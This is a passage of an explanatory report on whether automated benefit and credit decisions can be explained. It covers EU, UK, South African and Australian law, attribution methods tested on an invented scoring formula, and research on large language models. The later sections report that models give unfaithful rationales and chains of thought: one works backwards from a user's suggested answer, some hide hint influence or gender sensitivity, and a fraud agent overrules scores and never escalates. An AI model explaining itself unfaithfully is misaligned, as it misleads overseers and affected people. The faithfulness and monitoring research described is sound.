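These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of them. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

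Public authorities may have even longer for systems they already use. The requirements generally apply to an existing system only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cut-off for existing systems has moved to match the new deadlines. A benefits office that started using its software in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 to start keeping logs.

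It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so the right probably has little practical effect until December 2027. A claimant who relied on it now would risk a dispute over whether it applies yet, before the reasons for the decision were even discussed.

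### The UK and the duty to inquire

The UK has moved away from the EU's ban. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have been allowed to automate significant decisions if they provide certain safeguards, but sensitive data such as health records has stricter limits. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, people can get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the outcome.

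These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the result. DWP is trialling AI to select Universal Credit claims for review, and if staff are meaningfully involved, Article 22C doesn't protect the claimants. They can still use ordinary appeals, but they may not know that a model selected them.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule can fill the gap, the duty of UK public authorities to gather the information they need for a decision. The rule is usually traced to *Tameside*, a case the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and had to organise the selection before the school year began. The education secretary thought there was too little time, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate,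 and ordered the council to return to the previous plan. But he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers. Lord Diplock considered that the education secretary had not informed himself properly.

Huq applies the same reasoning to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. The official should investigate both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should investigate more thoroughly the more the decision depends on the system. Suppose the invented office's caseworkers made the final decision but nearly always followed the score. If most people with scores in the low fifties were entitled to their money and nobody at the office had checked, a court might find the suspensions unlawful.

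This would serve overseers well, because the person who signs the decision has to know whether the tool works. But courts apply a weak standard. An authority mostly decides for itself how far to inquire, and a court won't intervene just because further checks would have been sensible. It intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An office that had run one modest accuracy test might well meet that standard.

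Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that the ordinary standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the courts can keep the existing standard, because information about reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on a recommendation. Closer review would probably catch more bad systems, but courts would have to decide which interests justify it. Both approaches work only if someone brings a case, and the duty does not require the authority to tell claimants about the system.

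### South Africa and Australia

In January 2025, South Africa's High Court decided a case on the automated vetting of grant applicants without relying on a right to an explanation. The grant was worth 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month, and applicants had to have no income. According to Wits University, software checked their bank accounts and government databases. Regulations passed in 2022 allowed only online applications and, in many cases, made the software's decision final. The number of recipients fell from about 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million by 2022.

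One problem was that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A faithful explanation would not have fixed this. The agency could have accurately told an applicant that it refused the grant because 400 rand had reached their account, and the rule would still have excluded people who were entitled to help. The court found that the application process affected the rights to equality and social security, and it struck down the regulations that authorised the automated checks.

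The rules the campaigners objected to were in published regulations, an advantage that opponents of a learned model may lack. The government's appeal was due before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. If the ruling stands, it will give South African courts a way to reject an automated rule that excludes the people it should serve, even if the agency explains every refusal.

Australia is still working on its rules. iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the federal government moved to regulate the practice in 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge. Separately, a 2024 privacy act requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Like a public register, these descriptions would tell the public what kinds of decisions software makes.

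### What auditors, tribunals and legislators get

Rights to an explanation mostly help a tribunal indirectly, because someone has to request the explanation, notice a problem and appeal. The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 draft guidelines treat explanations as a way for individuals to check their data and challenge the decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. This helps a claimant who knows that a document arrived on time, but does little for people who do not know they have rights. A survey by the same authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

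Auditors need to examine cases together to find a fault that affects many people, like the one behind the unlawful Australian cancellations. The limited requirements for logs therefore matter more to them than the wording of the right to an explanation.

Regulators can demand much more than claimants can. The AI Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, lets the European Commission's AI Office enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. But the AI Office supervises only certain systems, such as those built into very large online platforms and those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If a benefits agency used a language-model agent built by the model's own developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the agency. The two regulators would have to cooperate to find out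 whether a wrong decision came from the model or from the way the agency used it. They could copy only the records that the developer and the agency had kept.

Legislators get the least information. None of the duties in the first table requires an agency to tell them how many people its software flagged or what share of those flags officials upheld. An MP who wants those figures, as Ben Spencer did, has to ask the department, which may not have collected them.

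## What can explanation methods show about a learned scoring model?

A learned model that combines hundreds of inputs is too complex to print in a letter, so an office would normally run a separate program that describes how the model behaves around one case. Common methods are counterfactual explanations, local linear approximation and Shapley values. All of them can work by giving the model altered inputs and recording the scores, so an auditor who can run the model but not inspect its internals can use them. The invented benefits office is a good test case because its formula is known, so the explanations can be checked against it.

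### Counterfactual explanations

The program finds a counterfactual by searching for a close case on the other side of the threshold, which requires a measure of distance between cases. For the claimant with two address changes, three late documents and nine months since the last review, the program might start by changing one input at a time.

| Change | New score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| One late document fewer | 48 | Continues |
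| One address change fewer | 43 | Continues |
| Review one month earlier | 51 | Stops |
| Review two months earlier | 49 | Continues |

The nearest case depends on how the program measures distance. If every unit counts the same, one late document is a smaller change than two months. But programs often divide each change by how much that input normally varies, to make months and documents comparable. Suppose address changes vary by 1 between claimants, late documents by 2 and months by 6. The distances are then 1 for the address change, 0.5 for the document and about 0.33 for the earlier review, which is now the nearest. Whether the letter mentions the claimant's lateness or the office's delay would therefore depend on a technical setting that the claimant never sees.

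In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions, on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. They then searched for the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual. This person had requested credit of 1,344, and the model would have accepted them if they had requested 1,382. Asking for more money should hardly make someone a safer borrower, so the counterfactual is a useful warning about the model.

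### Local linear approximation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. The program works in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Find the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to those scores.
4. Report the weights.

The claimant's original score is 53. A copy with two late documents scores 48, a copy with one address change scores 43, and a copy with eight months since the last review scores 51, so each late document adds 5 points, each address change 10, and each month since the last review 2. LIME would therefore return the office's real weights, and more copies would not change them.

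The simple formula usually fits a learned model only approximately. The weights then depend on how much the copies differ from the original case and on which copies the program draws, so two runs may give different explanations of the same decision. An auditor should at least ask how well the formula fits. The usual measure is the average squared gap between the formula's scores and the model's. For the invented office, that average is zero.

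### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the facts behind the score. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to share a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the average claimant has one address change, one late document and six months since the last review, so the average score is 27. The program starts from 27 and brings in a particular claimant's facts one at a time. Two address changes raise the expected score to 37, three late documents raise it to 47, and nine months since the last review raise it to 53.

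In a complex model, the size of each step can depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so the method averages over every possible order. Three inputs have six possible orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so programs average over a sample of them. The order makes no difference in the invented office because each input adds its points separately.

| Input | Claimant's points | Average points | Shapley value |
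|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Late documents | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| Months since last review | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| **Total** | **53** | **27** | **+26** |

The values add up exactly to the difference, which makes them attractive for a letter. But they are easy to misread, because they compare the claimant with the average person and do not directly measure the effect of a change. Address changes and late documents both have a value of +10, yet one fewer address change would lower the score by 10, while one fewer late document would lower it by only 5.

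With a weighted sum, the claimant can still work out each weight by dividing the feature's Shapley value by how far they are from the average on that feature. For example, the claimant has two more late documents than average and a Shapley value of +10 for late documents, so the weight is 10 divided by 2, or 5. This fails for someone whose count is exactly average, because their Shapley value is zero whatever the weight.

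### When a learned model replaces the formula

A learned model does not have to add the same number of points for every month. Suppose address changes and late documents still contribute 20 and 15 points, but training has replaced the 2 points per month with a curve. At nine months the curve gives 18 points, and its average over all claimants is 12, so the Shapley value is still +6. That value does not show whether the curve is rising, flat or falling near nine months.

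| Curve near nine months | Points at seven months | Points at nine months | Shapley value | Score if reviewed two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 14 | 18 | +6 | 49, payment continues |
| Flat | 18 | 18 | +6 | 53, payment stops |
| Falling | 22 | 18 | +6 | 57, payment stops |

All three curves can have the same average because they can differ elsewhere, for instance in the points for people whose last review was two years ago. A caseworker who saw only "+6 for months since last review" could not tell whether an earlier review would have prevented the loss of the payment.

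Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. They study methods that give each input a share of the result and have two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between this result and the average, and if the inputs act separately, the share of each must depend on that input alone. Shapley values have both properties. A user looks at the shares and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the score rises or falls with an input near this case. Specificity is the chance of recognising one possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is:

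specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading the shares can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both. The proof uses the same method as the curves above. For any behaviour near the case and any share, the researchers construct a model with that behaviour and that share by adjusting it far from the case.

The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to bend this way, as neural networks are, and a comparison group that includes people unlike the claimant. It doesn't apply to a weighted sum. It also concerns the worst case, and explanations might work better on the models agencies train. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the shares showed which way an input pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley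 values and a related method called integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but nobody could have known in advance when they would work.

The researchers suggest running the model many times on altered inputs relevant to the question. They calculate that for ten inputs, roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an input shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change too abruptly. An agency with its own copy of the model could do this easily, but a claimant could not. The claimant's question is much narrower, though, and a single run with seven months instead of nine would answer it.

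Shapley values and similar shares are also unreliable for ranking inputs that tend to occur together. People who move often may also get their letters late, so a model that relies mainly on address changes could predict overpayments as well as one that relies mainly on late documents. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The researchers checked the core proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A ranking that always puts address changes first misdescribes the model that relies on late documents. One that follows whichever model the office has just trained may flip at the next update, and one that leaves the two inputs unranked is incomplete. An auditor who sees late documents overtake address changes in the ranking after an update therefore shouldn't assume that the office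 has changed its policy.

### An error somewhere nearby

A claimant who receives an odd explanation might hope to use it to overturn the decision. To find out whether this can work, Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish three decisions about the same person. In the benefits office they would be:

- the decision that the full facts would justify, which is to suspend only people who really are being overpaid
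- the decision that the true probabilities would justify, which is to suspend people if the share of overpaid claimants among everyone with the same inputs is above a chosen limit
- the actual decision, which relies on the model's estimate of that share and on the inputs in the file

The actual decision is wrong on the facts if the claimant was not being overpaid, and wrong on the evidence if the true probability of overpayment was below the limit. Either finding gives the claimant a strong case, because it shows that the decision failed by the office's own aims. The case is much weaker if the claimant can show only that the model produces a wrong decision for a similar person, and weaker still if they can show only that its estimate for a similar person is inaccurate.

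The researchers then take an explanation that conflicts with common sense, assume that common sense is right, and work out what follows. For example, most people would agree that two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that a nearly identical applicant would have had a different outcome, the model must be wrong about one of the two, but the counterfactual does not show which.

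In an example adapted from theirs, a lender wants to lend to people who have a better than 50% chance of repaying. It knows one number about each applicant, x, which lies between 0 and 1. The true chance of repaying is x, but the lender's model estimates it as 2x if x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| | x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
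| Applicant | 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual neighbour | 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Lend | Refuse |

The lender is correct to refuse the applicant, even though the applicant could truthfully complain that someone almost identical would have got the loan. The lender's mistake is lending to that other person.

LIME reveals even less in this example. For an applicant with x = 0.60, it correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. The model's estimate of 80% is also too high, since the true chance is 60%. But the lender is right to lend to this applicant and to everyone within 0.1 of them, so the bad estimates that LIME exposes lead to no bad decisions in that range.

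The proofs also cover Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. They do not cover Shapley values, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods.

An error in a similar case can help an auditor decide which cases to investigate, but a tribunal will find it less persuasive because nearly every model makes some mistakes. This also limits what people can expect from the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, which suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. A counterfactual could help CK understand why the operator refused her contract, but it would rarely prove that her credit assessment was wrong.

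### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people evidence about the decision itself. The three kinds they describe are disagreement between equally good models, incorrect inputs, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about the same person. For example, if training had produced weights of 12, 4 and 1 that predicted overpayments as well as the office's 10, 5 and 2, the claimant would have scored 45 and kept the payment.

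Suppose the office trained 100 equally good models, and 70 of them would suspend the claimant. If suspension is right, 30 models are wrong, and if it is wrong, 70 are. A model picked at random from the process therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this claimant. In general:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that suspend, share that do not)

The result assumes that the inputs are correct and that the office has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The proposal is the most original of the three, but disagreement between models seems a better reason to send a case to a caseworker than to reverse the decision automatically. The suspension could still be more likely right than wrong, and the office never claimed to be certain. Agreement between the models would not prove much either, because 100 models trained on the same biased records can all make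 the same mistake.

Incorrect inputs are easier to challenge. A claimant who proves that a document arrived on time only needs to see the recorded inputs and the model's result for the corrected ones, and does not have to show anything about the model itself. An office that refused to accept the new result would cast doubt on its own model.

The model ignores facts for which it has no input. For example, the claimant may have been in hospital when the documents were due, or may have moved out during repairs and then back in, which the software counted as two address changes. The model could be right about most people with the same counts but wrong about someone with this history. Running the model again cannot settle this, so the claimant has to persuade an official that the new fact makes overpayment much less likely.

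Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this evidence, because it lets them express their point of view and obliges organisations to correct inaccurate data. They acknowledge that providing the evidence would be demanding, since an organisation would have to train several models to the same standards of fairness, and that letting people test its model might expose trade secrets.

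### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, regard information as sufficient to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it does not justify a reversal. They then ask how well counterfactuals serve people with different complaints.

A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have been offered an interview had they been white, they don't need to show that the model misjudged their ability. Freiesleben and colleagues see less value in counterfactuals largely because they deliberately set aside ethical objections like this one. In the benefits office, the counterfactual about an earlier review would also support a legal argument that people shouldn't suffer for the office's delay, even if claims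 left unreviewed for a long time do contain more errors.

It is difficult to find the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. Most programs look for changes a person could make, such as gaining work experience, so they leave out characteristics like age and ethnicity. Changing race alone or sex alone would also reveal nothing if an applicant would have succeeded only as a white man. Two protected characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

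Other people complain that a generally sound pattern does not fit them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan. That inference is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron, but this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A counterfactual that mentions his diet would help him only if he or an adviser knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply.

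Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. If a bank's letter tells a mortgage applicant that a certain debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, and the applicant knows that theirs is already lower, they might discover that the bank has recorded their debts incorrectly. But the letter could just as easily mention a different factor, and the applicant wouldn't notice the mistake. It's simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask them to confirm the details.

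Huang and Grote would let people test their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law, the statistics and previous cases. They would limit the number of attempts, because the answers can reveal how the model works or expose sensitive information. A few attempts would be enough for the claimant on 53 points to test the earlier review, the disputed document and the address history. A caseworker's help would be expensive, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is acceptable. A caseworker who works for the agency that made the decision would also have a conflict of interest, so an independent adviser might be more willing to look for weaknesses.

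### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) provides a ranking that an agency can use to choose a method. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether the explanation leaves out inputs that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They then decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores for Article 86, the right to an explanation, calculated with their ratings and formula. SHAP is a widely used method for calculating Shapley values, and DiCE searches for counterfactuals.

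| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first overall and for the articles on instructions, human oversight and technical documentation. Its perfect score for faithfulness seems to contradict the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which it did little better than guessing. The two groups probably mean different things by faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues credit SHAP with identifying the inputs that contributed to a result, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether its shares reveal what would happen if an input changed. The second meaning is the relevant one for a claimant who wants to know whether an earlier review would have saved the payment.

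The ratings are also expert judgements rather than measurements. The researchers asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then checked the literature and changed every estimate. They say the scores do not prove legal compliance and make sense only as comparisons between the ten methods. The ranking is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but an office would still have to test its chosen method on its own model.

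### What a simpler explanation leaves out

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) looks for limits that apply to every explanation method. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If the explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small fixed amount, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, and the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

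This is certain but not very informative, because the single disagreement might concern a combination of inputs that no claimant has ever had. Suppose a learned model uses the weights 10, 5 and 2 for nearly everybody, but a long, complicated table for people with more than eight address changes. A letter giving only the three weights misdescribes the model as a whole but is exactly right for the claimant on 53 points. Rao also shows that an explanation of cases similar to one person's can be at least as accurate as an equally complex explanation of all cases, since it has fewer cases to match. The length of a program is also an imperfect guide to how easily people understand it, since a caseworker may find a long list of plain rules easier than a short, obscure formula.

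Describing the whole model can become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Rao's general method divides the range of each input into steps and records a score for every combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and fifteen give a quadrillion. Many models are regular enough to be described with far fewer scores, but this is not guaranteed.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. A government could respond by restricting the models its agencies use.

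### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that when the stakes are high, organisations should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives one argument against later explanations: a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would equal the original model, which would then not be opaque in the first place. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly for tables of meaningful facts such as benefit records.

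Freiesleben and colleagues trained two decision trees on the German loan data. One was limited to three questions about each applicant, while the other had no limit and used up to 16. The short tree was right about 73% of applicants and the long one about 68%, probably because the long one had learned accidental details of the training data. The comparison was unfair to the long tree, since nobody had tried to make it accurate. And because 70% of the applicants were good risks, a lender that approved everybody would have done nearly as well as the short tree.

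The existence of many equally accurate models supports Rudin's case. If an office can choose among several, it can pick the most readable one without losing accuracy. But there may not be a readable one among them, especially if the inputs are photographs or free text instead of a few counts.

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for officials to investigate. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which builds a score mainly by adding up a separate curve for each input. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 and reported that the model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, age and gender. An early version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training. In a live pilot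 in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

The model's readability helped officials see and debate what each characteristic contributed, but it did not reveal either bias. The city found the biases by comparing wrong flags across groups, which requires knowing the results of the investigations and which groups the applicants belonged to. An opaque model would not necessarily have done better, and the city would have needed the same comparison to find out.

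## Can a large language model explain its own decision?

Suppose the benefits office dropped its formula, gave each claimant's file to a large language model, and told it to answer "suspend" or "continue" with a reason. The formula had three inputs and three weights, while the model has billions of parameters (numbers set during training) and reads whatever is in the file, such as forms, letters, phone notes and earlier decisions. A remark in a phone note or the order of the letters could affect the answer, and nobody has a list of the possible factors. Attribution methods such as Shapley values are hard to use here because they divide a score among a known set of inputs.

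But unlike the formula, the model can write an explanation in plain English. It can give a rationale after its answer, and many models also write a chain of thought before it. Both are easy to read, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also inspect the computation inside the model, which is much harder.

### Rationales written after the answer

A language model writes a rationale by producing text that is likely to follow the text so far. This process does not guarantee that the rationale matches the computation behind the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The researchers examined the model's internal computation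 and found a different method. One part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another part worked out that it ended in 5, and the model combined these results to get 95. They think the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training data. A rationale for suspending a benefit could likewise imitate official letters in the training data.

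Most overseers can't look inside the model, but they can change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model picks one of two answers about it and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. The researchers can check this without knowing what else influenced the model, because that word is the only difference between the two inputs.

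Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected the answers and explanations. Other language models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question with one or two facts changed, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

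gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

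However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Such cases were probably not typical, because when the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common after a change in education or occupation than after a change in sex or race.

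### A fraud investigator with good-sounding reasons

A rationale can also be faithful and still support the wrong decision. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent built to investigate simulated payments that were hard for an ordinary learned model to classify. The agent used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It could look up the payment, the learned model's score, the links between accounts, and the most similar known examples of fraud and of legitimate payments. It then had to either decide whether the payment was fraudulent or pass the case to a person, and write a rationale for its choice.

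On 60 cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 39 times. A simple rule that treated every score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right 43 times. The agent departed from that rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them.

In one of these cases, someone had moved 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The score was 0.677, which the agent called "the strongest piece of evidence". But it decided that the payment was legitimate because the nearest legitimate example was closer (at a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072). The payment was fraudulent. The agent gave the same kind of reason in all eight disagreements, so the rationale may well have described what drove the decision, even though the reason was poor. The agent never used its option to pass a case to a person.

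Sharma concludes that coherent rationales created misplaced confidence. But no fraud analysts took part, so the study cannot show how many people would have believed the agent. The sample is also small. If the agent's changes were as likely to be right as wrong, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time. And Llama 3.3 is far behind the best models of 2026, so a newer agent might do better. An office could easily repeat the comparison with its own agent and a simple score, and it should do so before letting the agent overrule the score.

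### The chain of thought

A chain of thought might seem more reliable than a rationale, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input when it writes the answer. But other parts of the input can still influence the answer directly. To find out whether the text mentions such influences, researchers plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
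3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the hint played a role.

If 30 answers out of 100 switched and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 12 of those 30, the model's score would be 40%.

Early in 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mentioned such cues much more often than other models. Even these models often failed to mention them. Later that year, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

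In March 2026, Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied greatly with the type of hint, but was not clearly higher for larger models.

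| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Benefits files often contain an earlier decision or a doctor's opinion, which resemble the two hints that models acknowledged least often. A model might follow a previous caseworker's suspicion but discuss only the late documents in its chain of thought.

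The higher scores in 2026 are not clear evidence of progress, because Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, where Chen and colleagues had got 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging them was broader, and the company hosting the model may have updated it in the meantime. Scores also depend on how the reasoning is judged. The figures above come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method mostly searched for keywords, so it could count a chain of thought that mentioned the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer. That method gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion.

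In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of this gap may be due to the instructions, which asked the models to select an answer and not to justify it. Even so, an overseer who sees only the final answer could miss something the model wrote in its chain of thought.

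An agency that rents its model may be unable to get the full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the suppliers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for some models. Summarizing creates another chance for an important influence to be left out. Newer models also solve harder problems without visible reasoning, which OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links to improvements in the underlying models.

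### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record every number that a model computes, but the numbers are hard to interpret because each of the model's artificial neurons takes part in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a replacement model that imitates part of the original. It is made up of features, units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They trace an answer as follows:

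1. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the next word of the answer.
3. Remove the weakest connections and group related features under a label.
4. Suppress or swap a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as expected.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affected the answer.

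They also found an unfaithful chain of thought. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5, while the chain of thought presented this as an ordinary calculation.

These are success stories, and Lindsey and colleagues are frank about how selective they are. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues describe several places where information gets lost:

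- On a small test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original for only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The researchers can add corrections that make the two match on a particular prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections.
- Removing weak connections typically cuts the number of units tenfold, but loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full diagram explained.
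- The method does not explain attention, the part of the model that selects which earlier words to use. In a 50-page benefits file, a trace might show that a phone note affected the answer without showing why the model picked out that note.

Each trace also covers only one word, or part of a word. Tracing the word "suspend" could be useful if the model answered immediately, but if it first wrote 800 words of reasoning, the important step could be anywhere in them.

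Research in 2026 has made tracing less laborious. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group and label the features, which researchers used to do by hand. The model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts similar to the one about Dallas. However, the researchers already knew what that step should be, and nobody knows that for a real benefits file.

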